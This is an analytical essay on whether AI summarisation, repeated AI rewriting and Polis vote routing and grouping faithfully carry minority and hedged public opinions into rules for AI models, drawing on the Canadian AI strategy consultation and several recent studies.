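To study minorities, Zhu and colleagues gathered 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about US tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They identified minorities in two ways. They asked participants whether they thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and they used *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, to find opinions far from everyone else's. The two groups overlapped by less than 10 per cent. Dana might assume that everyone wants to know when an AI is guessing, so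 she would not call herself a minority, even if nobody else had written anything like her request.

Minority opinions scored lower for representativeness. Among people who considered their own view unusual, the gap was about 0.02 on the AI question and up to 0.08 on tariffs. A gap of 0.08 is about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale, and about as large as the difference in average score between the best and worst of the 18 models. Changing the model might therefore help a minority less than one would hope.

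Zhu and colleagues attribute the larger gap on tariffs to the smaller number of minority opinions on that question, which made them easier for models to overlook. But the tariff question also had two sides, while the AI question was open-ended, so two questions are not enough to separate the two explanations.

The gap is also only as reliable as the trained judge, whose scores correlate at about 0.48 with people's own ratings. Random mistakes would mostly average out over 1,000 opinions, but a judge that scored unusual opinions too low would produce a gap even if the summaries were fair.

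### More opinions, and opinions in a different order

Average scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. Zhu and colleagues see this as the models failing to use larger inputs. It could also mean that the first 100 opinions already contain most of the common positions, in which case levelling off would be reasonable for a short summary.

An average barely reflects rare views in either case. Suppose one person in 100 holds a view, and leaving it out of the summary lowers that person's score from 0.6 to 0.3. The average falls by only 0.003, which is less than the margin of error for most of the models. An organiser who looked only at averages could recruit more people to capture rare opinions and not notice that the summary had left those opinions out.

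The order of the opinions might also affect a summary, for example if the model gave most weight to the beginning of a long document. The first version of the DeliberationBank paper listed sensitivity to order among its findings, but its results section reported no test of it. An appendix to the revised version reports a test that found no effect. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) still cites the study as evidence that summaries are sensitive to input order. An organiser can easily test for an order effect by shuffling the opinions and running the model again.

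### Canada's AI consultation

In October 2025, Canada's department of Innovation, Science and Economic Development (ISED) asked the public about the country's next AI strategy. More than 11,300 people and organisations sent in about 64,600 answers to 26 questions. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), the department used four language models to sort the answers and identify common themes, and human reviewers then checked and refined the results. The consultation included the same summarising step as an elicitation chain, although it was about government policy rather than rules for a model. ISED also published the raw answers.

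Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, used those answers to audit two of the report's eight topic summaries, each six sentences long. After filtering, 2,496 English responses remained on education and skills and 2,757 on safe AI and public trust. Mahajan turned every response and every summary sentence into an embedding and gave each participant a *coverage* score:

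c(i) = max over j of cos(eᵢ, sⱼ)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of participant i's whole response and sⱼ is the embedding of summary sentence j. The cosine (cos) is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have little in common. Each participant's coverage is the similarity between their response and the closest of the six summary sentences.

The official summaries had an average coverage of 0.514 for education and 0.533 for trust. For comparison, Mahajan repeatedly drew six participants at random and treated their responses as the summary. These random sets averaged 0.565 and 0.579, so the official summaries scored 9.1 and 8.0 per cent lower.

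Mahajan counted participants as excluded if their coverage was more than one standard deviation below the average. By this definition, the education summary excluded 16.9 per cent of participants and the trust summary 15.3 per cent. We can learn almost nothing about the quality of the summaries from these totals, because about 16 per cent of any bell-shaped distribution lies that far below its average. If a better summary had raised everyone's coverage by the same amount, the same people would still count as excluded.

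Mahajan used an algorithm to group similar responses, then had a language model read ten typical examples from each group and name the group.

| Topic | Group | People | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI and its implications | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Building trust through education and regulation | 584 | 1.7% |
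| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Holistic education and community engagement | 304 | 34.5% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
| Education | Workforce skills for the digital economy | 335 | 0.0% |

Mahajan concludes that exclusion is concentrated among people who criticise or distrust AI. This is true of the most excluded group in each topic, but there are exceptions. The education summary covered nearly all of the sceptics in one group of 304. On trust, the published rates imply that only about ten people were excluded across two groups missing from the table, one of which consists of 415 people sceptical of AI's trustworthiness.

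The gap is smaller when all the critical groups are combined. On education, the three groups whose names express criticism contain 864 people, of whom 34 per cent count as excluded, compared with 8 per cent of everyone else, a retention ratio of about 0.72. On trust, the ratio is about 0.75 for the critical groups combined, but 0.13 for the most distrustful group alone. These ratios depend on Mahajan's cut-off for exclusion, although the groups stay in the same order with stricter or looser cut-offs.

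### Which submissions scored badly

Mahajan also estimated how a response's style affected its coverage, adjusting for its other measured features. The shortest fifth of responses scored 0.039 lower on education and 0.037 lower on trust, about a third of a standard deviation. Dana's request is nine words long, so it would probably score lower than a paragraph making the same point.

Assertive wording, such as "must" or "essential", raised coverage by about 0.02 on both topics. Hedged wording raised it too, by 0.003 on education and 0.014 on trust, perhaps because policy documents also use cautious language. (The paper's discussion section describes direct language as a disadvantage, which contradicts these estimates.)

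Responses that were unusual for their group lost 0.010 in coverage on education and 0.006 on trust. In a second analysis, which used the degree of unusualness instead of a yes-or-no category, unusualness was the strongest predictor of low coverage. Part of this result comes from the method, because Mahajan measured both unusualness and coverage as distances between embeddings. A response far from its neighbours is likely to be far from any summary sentence as well.

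People who scored badly on one topic were more likely to score badly on the other. Of the 2,392 people who answered on both topics, 154 were counted as excluded on both, compared with about 54 expected by chance. Either the summaries repeatedly missed the same kind of person, or the measure repeatedly gave low scores to the same kind of writing.

### Does low coverage mean a view was left out?

A summary has to generalise, and this can lower the coverage score. In Mahajan's example, a participant writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession. A summary that mentions "concerns about job displacement" includes this worry, but the two texts would be only moderately similar. Mahajan therefore treats low coverage as a reason to investigate, not as proof that a view was left out.

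One of the audit's results suggests the problem is serious. The audit counts half the people in the group named "Trust through transparency and regulation" as excluded, yet the official summary begins "Public trust in AI hinges on transparency, accountability and robust governance." Unless the group's name is misleading, the summary includes their main point and the measure failed to detect it.

The score can also overstate how much of a participant's view a summary covers. Participants could answer up to three questions on each topic, and Mahajan joined each person's answers into one text. If one answer closely matches a summary sentence, the participant may count as covered even if the summary leaves out their other answers.

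The finding about the most distrustful group is better supported. The trust summary mentions that many people "expressed strong skepticism toward generative AI", but then describes them as demanding strict regulation and penalties. Many people in the group with 88 per cent exclusion doubted that anyone could hold technology companies to account. Presenting their distrust as a request for more rules changes its meaning, so the summary seems to have altered their views as well as omitting some of them.

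The random comparison is less convincing. Mahajan accepts that six randomly chosen responses would be useless to a minister, but they have two advantages in the scoring. They are full responses, often longer than a sentence, and they answer the same questions in the same everyday style as the texts they are compared with. Mahajan's methods section describes a version of the official summary rewritten to remove differences in style, which could have helped to test the effect of style, but the main results don't include its score.

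Chance is also a more plausible explanation than the paper suggests. Mahajan reports a probability below 0.1 per cent that a random draw would do as badly as the official summaries. But both summaries scored only about 2.1 standard deviations below the average draw, and in a bell-shaped distribution about 2 per cent of draws would be that low. On a second measure, which compared the overall spread of opinions with the spread of the summary sentences, the trust summary was less than one standard deviation worse than the average draw, which is unremarkable.

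Mahajan also extracted key phrases from the responses and the summaries. About 80 per cent of the summaries' phrases came from participants, but only 13 to 18 per cent of participants' phrases appeared in the summaries. Mahajan calls this pattern "inconsistent with good-faith compression", but participants used more than 2,200 different phrases on each topic, and even a fair six-sentence summary could not include most of them.

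Finally, the audit scored only the two topic summaries. Elsewhere, ISED's report describes people as divided between optimism and scepticism and includes warnings about an AI bubble and environmental damage. A reader of the whole report would therefore learn more about the critics than the coverage scores suggest. The audit is good evidence that the summaries represented some critics much worse than other participants, but weak evidence of how many people they left out.

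### Was it the model or the people using it?

Mahajan attributes the losses to the way language models summarise, but the audit cannot show this because staff chose the questions and the format, and reviewers checked the models' work. BetaKit's *Canada’s new AI strategy is off to a bad start* quotes ISED as saying that it had "paraphrased or taken directly" parts of the models' output. Nobody outside the department can tell which sentences a model wrote, or whether a critical sentence disappeared before or after a person edited the draft. Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, says that ISED aimed to sort at least 90 per cent of answers correctly. A correctly sorted answer can still be missing from the text.

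ISED's expert task force provides a rough comparison. Its 28 members wrote 32 reports, which the department summarised in the same way. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, gave the reports to ChatGPT and Perplexity and compared their summaries with the official one. The new summaries included disagreements that the official one had played down, such as whether broad regulation would build trust or put Canadian companies at a disadvantage.

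This suggests that a language model doesn't inevitably erase disagreement. But Geist had asked for areas of disagreement, so the instructions may explain the difference better than any editing by officials. If they do, organisers could reduce the loss by asking for disagreements.

Nobody appears to have tested how well people working without AI would have summarised the same Canadian responses. Lazar and Manuali think it plausible that civil servants also lose information and introduce bias when they process very large amounts of text.

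Older research on other kinds of text gives mixed results. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) found that 100 human-written summaries of Amazon and Yelp reviews represented reviewers' differing views less fairly than summaries by an early ChatGPT model. In *An Exploration of Post-Editing Effectiveness in Text Summarization* (2022), people either wrote summaries of Reddit posts and news articles from scratch or edited a draft. Raters scored the summaries written from scratch highest for coverage. This second study is closer to ISED's process, in which people revised a model's work, but its AI drafts came from much weaker models than today's.

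ISED's *Engagements on Canada's next AI strategy*, a web page that condenses the report, shortens the trust summary further. It keeps three bullet points about oversight, risks and compliance, and leaves out the sentence about scepticism.

### Losing the same people twice

Some critics were missing from the consultation before anyone summarised it. ICLMG, a Canadian civil liberties coalition, reports in *Civil Society Launches People’s Consultation on AI* that over 160 organisations and experts signed an open letter against it. The letter, which BCCLA published as *Civil Society and Human Rights Groups Reject “National Sprint” on AI Strategy*, asked the government to extend the deadline by about three months and appoint a more representative task force. The government did not extend the deadline, and Scassa reports that the group announced a boycott and set up a rival consultation.

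Losses from recruitment and summarising would multiply. Suppose 40 per cent of the public are critical of AI, but critics are three-quarters as likely as others to respond. Critics would make up 33 per cent of respondents. If the summary had a retention ratio of 0.72, like the one implied for education, they would make up about 26 per cent of the people it covers.

The real result could be better or worse. If the boycott mainly removed the most radical critics, the views of those who remained might be easier to summarise. But if Zhu and colleagues are right that models leave out opinions because those opinions are rare, poor recruitment would also make the summary less fair. The errors would then compound in the strict sense, because the first would increase the second.

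No published study appears to have measured whether summaries leave out the same people that recruitment misses. Mahajan had no demographic data on participants and removed responses in French, so the audit can't show whether French speakers fared worse. Zhu and colleagues recorded participants' age, sex and ethnicity, but reported the representativeness gap only for people with minority opinions. Summaries excluded 154 people on both Canadian topics, which shows that the same person can be left out more than once, but all of these people had been recruited.

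### Would an AI judge notice?

An organiser might ask a second language model to check whether a summary represents everyone. Zhu and colleagues tested this by giving several general-purpose models the same opinions and summaries that people had rated. The models' scores never correlated above 0.4 with people's ratings on any of the four qualities tested. For representativeness, the highest correlations were around 0.30 to 0.35. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest average correlation of the general-purpose models across all four qualities, at only about 0.20.

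An AI judge with a correlation of 0.35 would be a weak safety check. Suppose an organiser asks it to find the fifth of participants whom a summary represents worst. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the judge would identify about 36 per cent of them, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing. The specially trained judge, with a correlation of 0.48, would find about 42 per cent.

Two people with the same opinion may rate the same summary differently, so even a perfect judge could not reach a correlation of 1 with people's ratings. Newer models may also do better than those in the study. Until someone shows that they do, a high score from an AI judge is weak evidence that a summary has kept unusual opinions.

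## Do errors grow when AI rewrites its own output several times?

A summary is rarely the last text a model writes in an elicitation chain. Models may then merge summaries, turn them into statements and redraft the statements as rules. Zhu and colleagues measured how models treat unusual opinions in a single summary, but a small fault in one pass could grow, fade or stay the same over the next four passes.

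Researchers can study this with a *transmission chain*, a method that psychologist Frederic Bartlett introduced in 1932. One person retells a story, the next retells that version, and so on, as in the game of telephone. Researchers then compare each version with the original. When language models replace people, each output becomes the next input, which doesn't include the original or any earlier version.

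### Texts that drift to the same place

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) tested six models in chains of 50 steps. Each chain started from one of 20 human-written texts, and the models were told to rephrase the text, continue it or take inspiration from it. Every combination was run five times. Software scored each version for toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, difficulty and length.

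Texts often drifted towards a particular value, wherever they had started. Perez and colleagues call this value an *attractor*, and they estimated it by fitting a straight line:

value after 50 steps = I + s × value at the start

The slope, s, is the share of an initial difference between two texts that remains. If s is below 1, repeating the process moves texts towards the attractor's position, I/(1 − s). The attractor's strength is 1 − s. Suppose I is 0.3 and s is 0.4 on a scale of positivity. A text that starts at 0.9 ends at 0.66, and one that starts at 0.1 ends at 0.34. Both have moved towards the attractor at 0.5, and 40 per cent of the gap between them is left. With a strength of 1, the final text's tone would not depend on the original's.

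Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, task and property. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because texts at either end of a fixed scale can only move inwards. The strength of the attractors is more informative. Toxicity had the strongest, and its scores quickly fell to nearly zero. Rephrasing, the task closest to the work a model does in an elicitation chain, produced weaker attractors than the two freer tasks. Still, if Dana had sworn at her chatbot for bluffing, a few rewrites might keep her request but remove the anger that showed how much she cared.

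Results after the first step predicted later results poorly. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, a Mistral model wrote less toxic texts than a small Llama model after one step, but after nine steps the Llama model's texts were much less toxic. An organiser who tested each model on only one step could choose the wrong one for a chain of several.

### Facts lost in translation

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, studied changes in facts rather than tone. They had small models translate English texts into another language and back up to 100 times. A stronger model split each version into claims and checked them against the original. In one chain of translations through Thai, the original text described a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs wrecked a passing car. By the tenth round a bus had received the fine, and by the fiftieth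 the bus was receiving compensation.

When the Llama model translated news articles, factual accuracy fell about 4.5 times as fast through Thai as through French. Using two models in the same chain sometimes helped. Through Thai, Llama and Mistral together did better than Mistral alone but worse than Llama alone, so the benefit probably came from having the weaker model do less of the translation.

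Mohamed and colleagues conclude that more complex chains often lose more, but part of their evidence compares chains of different lengths. When each round passed through French and Thai, 6.3 per cent of the claims in the text still matched the original after ten rounds. Adding Chinese and German lowered this to 5.4 per cent. However, a round with four languages takes five translations instead of three, so after ten rounds the text had been translated 50 times rather than 30, and the extra translations could explain the whole difference.

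After 100 rounds, both figures were about 4 per cent, and the losses had levelled off only because so little remained.

### From "could be" to "are"

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how certain a text sounds, a quality that matters more to public consultation. They had five models rewrite 397 findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Another model then read each original and its rewrite in both orders and judged which sounded more certain.

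A single paraphrase changed the certainty of 38 to 64 per cent of the scientific findings, depending on the model, and of 24 to 38 per cent of the radiology sentences. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

Belem and colleagues then had each model paraphrase its own output, for five passes in total, and compared every version with the original. For scientific findings, most of the shifts in certainty, both up and down, came in the first pass, and the totals then stayed roughly level. For radiology, the share of sentences that sounded more certain than the original was still rising at the fifth pass. With Claude Haiku 4.5, it went from 20 to 40 per cent. The share that sounded less certain hardly moved. In one chain, the wording about small collections of fluid around the lungs changed from "could be" to "may be present", and then to "are present".

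In the radiology chains, sentences that had become more certain rarely switched direction, and did so less often than sentences that had become less certain.

Belem and colleagues say that these shifts compound, but they don't show compounding in the strict sense, where existing error makes the next increase larger. Claude Haiku's first pass added 20 percentage points, and the next four added about 5 each, for a total of about 40 per cent. The total would have been 67 per cent if every unaffected sentence had kept a 20 per cent chance of becoming more certain at each pass and none had gone back. But counting sentences ignores the size of each shift. A sentence that goes from "could be" to "may be" to "are" counts only once, so the errors may have become more serious even as new ones became rarer.

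It is unclear why the results for the two kinds of text differed so much. The radiology sentences had about three times as many hedging words, such as "may" and "possibly", so there was more for later passes to remove. Belem and colleagues also told the models to avoid copying phrases from the scientific findings, but not from the radiology sentences. A model that must replace nearly every phrase may change most of the hedges in the first pass, while a model free to copy can leave some for later passes to change. Using the same instructions for both sets would show how much of the difference comes from the subject matter.

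The judge also makes mistakes. When the researchers tried an early version on 100 pairs designed to be equally certain, it rated nine rewrites as more certain and four as less certain. Some of the initial 20 per cent may be false alarms, although a steady rate of false alarms would not explain a rise to 40 per cent. Most of the shifts were also slight. When models rewrote the scientific findings as news, 44 to 75 per cent of the rewrites differed in certainty, but only 4 to 16 per cent differed clearly.

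### Bigger models, better prompts and lower temperature

Belem and colleagues tested possible remedies on single rewrites, so their results don't show what would happen over a whole chain. Larger models helped with some tasks but not others:

| Models, smallest first | Science rewritten as news: certainty changed | Radiology paraphrased: certainty changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 75%, 67%, 56% | 29%, 27%, 27% |
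| GPT-5.4 nano, mini, full size | 44%, 40%, 46% | 26%, 11%, 19% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.5 Flash | 75%, 70% | 24%, 19% |

They also added instructions to the prompts for scientific findings. Telling models to preserve the meaning and invent nothing reduced the number of changes but did not remove the bias towards certainty. Adding an instruction to preserve the degree of certainty made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. With all three instructions, 40 per cent of paraphrases still changed, compared with 51 per cent without them. For news rewriting, the figure fell from 64 to 42 per cent.

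The prompt removed most of the bias but left much of the variance. It would help an organiser who wanted to know how confident participants were on average across hundreds of statements, since the remaining errors would largely cancel, but it would be less useful to Dana, whose view depends on one sentence.

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next word, which is called greedy decoding. Mohamed and colleagues found that at a temperature close to zero, factual accuracy slipped in the first two rounds of translation and then held steady, while at a temperature of 1 it kept falling. But Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding increased the share of rewrites with changed certainty by 9 to 20 per cent, mostly by making them sound more certain.

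The two results are compatible if a low temperature removes random errors but not a model's habits. When the most likely wording is also the more confident one, a model that always picks it will nearly always sound confident. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) shows how a chain can be stable without being faithful to the original. In its experiments, models rephrased sentences 50 times. With greedy decoding, most chains soon settled on one sentence or began repeating a short cycle. A Llama model that started with "We begin with a prologue" ended up alternating between "The story commences with a prologue" and "The narrative begins with a prologue", neither of which keeps the "we".

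### Opinions that harden

None of these chains passed along opinions. The closest test on opinion data comes from *Stance Drift* (Liu, Bien and colleagues, 2026). It has only two steps, but the task changes between them, as it does in an elicitation chain. A model received one of 112 debating propositions and a position on it, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and wrote a short argument for that position. The same model, with no memory of the first step, then read the argument and chose the position it expressed.

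None of the nine models recovered the original position more than 70 per cent of the time. The models did worst on mild opinions. GPT-5.4 preserved "agree strongly" in 99.6 per cent of cases but "agree" in only 14.7 per cent, and it usually turned mild positions into strong ones. Liu and colleagues left longer chains to future work, so the effect of repeating the process can only be projected. If the same rates held for every proposition, only about 2 per cent of mild supporters would still count as mild after two rounds. The error would then level off, because nearly everyone would already be at the extreme.

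Some positions reversed completely. When GPT-5.4 had to argue mildly that "The use of AI should be abandoned", human readers judged that all 20 of its arguments disagreed with the proposition, so the error arose in the writing step. For mild disagreement with the same proposition, the readers recognised the arguments as mild, but the model classified them as strong, so the error arose in the reading step. Correcting only one step would have left errors from the other. This part of the study covered one proposition and nine readers, and individual readers matched the majority's judgement only 74 per cent of the time, so the boundary between "agree" and "agree strongly" is partly subjective.

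Asking GPT-5.4 to check its work as an impartial reviewer would, and giving it more time to reason, raised its overall rate from 59 to 78 per cent. But it preserved neutral positions less often than when it did the same check without the extra time.

A participant's own comment contains more information than the word "agree", so rewriting real comments might cause less drift, but it still causes some. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models to improve people's social media posts while preserving their voice and meaning. The models tended to shift posts in a consistent direction, for example towards gun control and against atheism, even when the rewritten post still supported the writer's side.

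Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled what happens when people read and respond to these altered posts. In their model, each person's opinion is a weighted average of their original view and the opinions they read. Suppose everyone starts at 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives their original view a weight of 20 per cent, and the AI moves every message a tenth of the way towards 0.80. The first messages read as 0.53, but opinions eventually settle at about 0.59, nearly three times the initial shift. They settle there because people keep giving some weight to their original views. This is a mathematical result, not an experiment with people, but it suggests that people placed between AI steps may adopt a bias instead of correcting it.

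### What this means for an elicitation chain

Suppose a summary says "Some participants felt that the AI should perhaps label guesses about medicine." A model that merges it with other summaries could drop "perhaps", and a later rewrite could drop "some" and produce "Participants want the AI to label guesses about medicine." The results on certainty make the loss of "perhaps" plausible. Losing "some" would be at least as serious, because it presents a few people's view as everyone's. None of these studies measured how often models drop such words.

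Drafting the rules may be the step most likely to remove hedges. Claude Haiku changed the certainty of 48 per cent of scientific findings when asked to paraphrase them, and 75 per cent when asked to write them in the style of a newspaper. Rules are usually even more assertive than news, so a single draft could remove all the doubt that earlier steps had preserved.

The long-run results are harder to apply to elicitation chains. Attractors appear when a model repeats the same task, but the steps of an elicitation chain differ, and one step might undo another's drift. Geng and colleagues found that alternating between prompts or models produced more varied sentences, although some still recurred. Real chains also have a handful of AI steps, not 50 or 100, so the first few passes in the experiments are the most relevant. Real chains also combine many people's comments, while each of these experiments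 followed one text at a time.

People often check the text between steps. A reviewer could put "some" and "perhaps" back, but only if they have the original comments. People also remove hedges themselves. When Belem and colleagues applied their judge to news reports that people had written about the same scientific findings, 24 per cent differed from the original in certainty, compared with 44 to 75 per cent for the models. The comparison is rough because the journalists were not working from the same instructions.

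## How do vote collection and grouping decide which statements survive?

Some steps in an elicitation chain rewrite what people said, but Polis usually keeps a statement in its author's wording, including hedges such as "perhaps". Whether a statement stays on the list depends on how many people see it, how they vote, and how the software groups the voters.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the platform they built handles votes:

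1. The software gives each participant one statement at a time to vote on.
2. It records the votes in a table of participants and statements, and fills the empty cells with averages.
3. It reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike sit close together.
4. It divides the people on the map into two to five groups.
5. It scores each statement by how far every group agrees with it.

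Organisers can then keep the statements with the highest scores, as Anthropic did.

### Who sees which statement

In a Polis conversation about regulating Uber in Taiwan, people submitted 197 statements, but the average participant voted on only about 11 of them, according to *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022). The software picks each person's next statement at random, but some statements are much more likely to be picked than others. It gives priority to new statements, statements likely to produce consensus, and statements that help place participants on the map (The Computational Democracy Project's platform documentation, *Comment Routing*).

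Gelauff took the exact rule from the source code. A statement's chance of appearing next is proportional to its priority:

priority = [(1 − p) × a × (1 + E) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

S is the number of votes the statement has received. The estimated agreement rate, a, is (agreements + 1)/(S + 2), and the estimated pass rate, p, is (passes + 1)/(S + 2). E is larger for statements that separate people on the map. The last factor helps new statements. It starts at 9 and falls to 3 after ten votes.

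When E is the same, a statement that voters agree with gets much higher priority than one they disagree with. After ten votes, a is 11/12 for a statement that everyone agreed with and 1/12 for one that everyone disagreed with. Squaring this 11-fold difference gives the first statement 121 times the priority of the second. After 30 votes, the ratio is 961.

This can be a sensible use of people's time when organisers want common ground, since a statement that ten people in a row have rejected is unlikely to become a rule. Passes are more worrying because they lower both a and 1 − p. For the same E, three disagreements cut a new statement's priority to about a fifth, but three passes cut it to about an eightieth. People may pass because a statement is confusing or because it concerns a problem they don't have.

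Three votes are also very little evidence. If 75 per cent of people would agree with a statement, the chance that none of the first three voters agrees is 1 in 64. Among 275 such statements, about four would get no agreement from their first three voters.

Polis has not always used this rule, and gave every statement the same priority until January 2018 and again, because of a bug, between March 2025 and July 2026. Any elicitation chain that used the affected software in those 16 months collected votes differently from how the documentation describes. Equal priority isn't necessarily worse, because a statement's exposure no longer depends on luck in its first few votes, but people spend more time on unpopular statements. Gelauff suggests treating the bug as a natural experiment. Comparing conversations from before and during it could show how much routing affects the results, and might help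 explain why agreement is so common on Polis.

Under any routing rule, people who leave early never see what others submit later, and Gelauff found that only about 8.5 per cent of participants came back for a second session. In the simulated polls in *Rules Before Oracles* (Syed, Zanker and Silaghi, 2026), the range of reasons voters saw varied about five times as much between voters in the same run as between runs.

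### What moderators take out

Moderators rejected about 45 per cent of the statements that participants submitted across 112 of Gelauff's conversations, but a few very large conversations dominate that figure. The median rejection rate was 14 per cent in conversations where participants could vote on nearly every statement, and 30 per cent in those where the list was too long for that.

People had often voted on a statement before a moderator removed it. Polis then ignores those votes, but they give some idea of what moderators were removing. Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements with others from the same conversations that had similar numbers of votes. Agreement with the rejected ones was 9.3 percentage points lower, mostly because passes were 6.7 points higher. The 2.6-point difference in disagreement could be due to chance. Moderators therefore seem to have removed unclear or irrelevant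 statements more than unpopular ones, though the comparison can't include statements rejected before anyone voted.

Polis doesn't show participants whether a moderator accepted their statement. If a moderator rejected Dana's request as a duplicate of "The AI should be honest", she wouldn't know to resubmit it in clearer words.

Organisers can't edit statements, so to fix a typo they have to reject the original and submit a new version. In 61 per cent of conversations, organisers added statements after voting had begun. About 10 per cent of these added statements closely resembled something a participant had already written, while only 0.2 per cent resembled something a participant wrote later. Some organisers were probably rewording participants' statements and resubmitting them. A resubmitted statement starts with no votes, and the data list it as the organiser's.

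### Filling the gaps

Polis codes agreement as +1, disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0, and fills in each missing vote with the average of the votes on that statement. The average participant in Anthropic's experiment reportedly voted on 34 of 275 statements, so 88 per cent of that participant's entries would be averages of other people's votes.

Grossi says this way of filling gaps may be crude, and raises a democratic objection to filling them at all, because doing so attributes opinions to people who never expressed them. The practical effect is smaller than it may seem, because Polis uses the filled-in values only to place people on the map and calculates the final scores from real votes. A wrong guess about Dana can put her in the wrong group, but it can't add a vote for a statement she never saw.

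Filling in missing votes with averages also makes people look more moderate than they are. Polis corrects for this by moving each person away from the centre by a factor of √(C/Cₚ), where C is the number of statements and Cₚ is the number that person voted on. For someone who voted on 34 of 275 statements, the factor is about 2.8. The correction assumes that a person's missing votes would have been much like their actual ones. Small and colleagues acknowledge that routing violates this assumption, because people tend to see the most divisive statements first.

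Polis draws the map using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which people's votes differ most. In the Uber conversation, the first direction captured 22 per cent of the variation in votes and roughly separated supporters of Uber from opponents. The second captured 6.2 per cent. The other 72 per cent did not appear on the map, so it did not affect the groups.

A person's vote on one statement barely changes their position on the map. If 30 people out of 1,000 share Dana's view about labels but otherwise vote like everyone else, they will be scattered across the map and not form a group.

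### How many groups are there?

The software sorts people into groups using *k-means*, which places a chosen number of centre points on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats. Polis tries two to five groups and selects the number that puts people closest to their own group relative to the next nearest group. To keep the display steady, it switches to a new number only after that number has come out best four times in a row.

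The method always divides participants into at least two groups, so the two groups in Anthropic's experiment are not evidence that the public had two camps.

Each time new votes arrive, the software starts from its previous result, so the groups can depend on the order of the votes. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, within the same permitted range. The recalculated number matched the reported one in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33, and was lower in 9.

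| Number of groups | Share of conversations, as reported by Polis | Share of conversations, recalculated from final votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.6% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 13.4% |
| 4 | 5.3% | 13.4% |
| 5 | 2.6% | 10.7% |

Gelauff cautions that neither number of groups is more correct. The disagreement is harder to deal with than an ordinary mistake because there is no true number for organisers to find. Gelauff advises them to run their own analysis after voting closes and to decide beforehand what they want to learn from it.

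### How grouping changes the ranking

The number of groups matters because group-aware consensus multiplies the groups' agreement rates together. The example below uses invented votes and a cut-off of 0.723, where Anthropic's list ended.

| | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in group 1 | 85% | 98% |
| Agreement in group 2 | 85% | 74% |
| Score with two groups | 0.7225 | 0.7252 |
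| Score after group 2 splits into two, each with the same agreement as before | 0.614 | 0.537 |

With two groups, B narrowly passes the cut-off and A narrowly misses it. If the software splits the second group in half, and agreement in each half is the same as it was in the whole, A's score becomes 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.614 and B's becomes 0.98 × 0.74 × 0.74 = 0.537. A now ranks first, although nobody has changed a vote, because the split makes B's weaker group count twice.

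Neither statement would now pass a fixed cut-off of 0.723, because multiplying by another number below 1 lowers every score. If agreement is equal across groups, a statement needs about 85 per cent agreement to pass with two groups, 90 per cent with three and 94 per cent with five. Organisers who keep a fixed number of statements avoid this problem, but they would still replace B with A.

Taking the geometric mean of the agreement rates, which for three groups is the cube root of their product, would make scores comparable when the number of groups differs. The ranking would still reverse, because A's score would stay at 0.85 while B's fell from 0.852 to 0.813. Ranking statements by their lowest agreement rate in any group would put A first in both cases. But splitting a group could also change this ranking if its two halves disagreed with each other.

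Gelauff compared the numbers of groups but not the statements each grouping would select, so the study doesn't show how often such reversals happen. Reversals are most likely where many statements have similar scores, as was the case around Anthropic's cut-off. Anthropic's votes are public, so a researcher could regroup the participants and count how many of the selected statements change.

The scores also depend on how many people voted. Polis estimates a group's agreement rate as (agreements + 1)/(votes + 2), which pulls estimates from small samples towards one half. A statement that everyone agrees with scores 0.694 after four votes in each of two groups and 0.735 after five, so it needs at least five votes per group to pass a cut-off of 0.723. This minimum would rarely matter for a typical statement in Anthropic's experiment, which received well over 100 votes, but it could exclude a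 statement that was submitted late or that the routing had given low priority.

### What the score protects, and what it drops

Suppose a conversation has one group of 800 people and another of 200, many of whom speak a second language at home. "The AI should always answer in English" has 90 per cent support in the large group and 10 per cent in the small one. "The AI should answer in whatever language the user writes in" has 70 per cent in both. By a simple count, the first statement wins by 74 per cent to 70. Under group-aware consensus, the first scores 0.09 and the second 0.49, so the majority can't impose a rule that the minority rejects. Small and colleagues designed the score to protect against a tyranny of the majority.

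The score also suits writing rules because statements that all groups support are less likely to conflict. A list that included each side's favourite statements could contain both a rule that an AI must label every guess and a rule that it must never label one.

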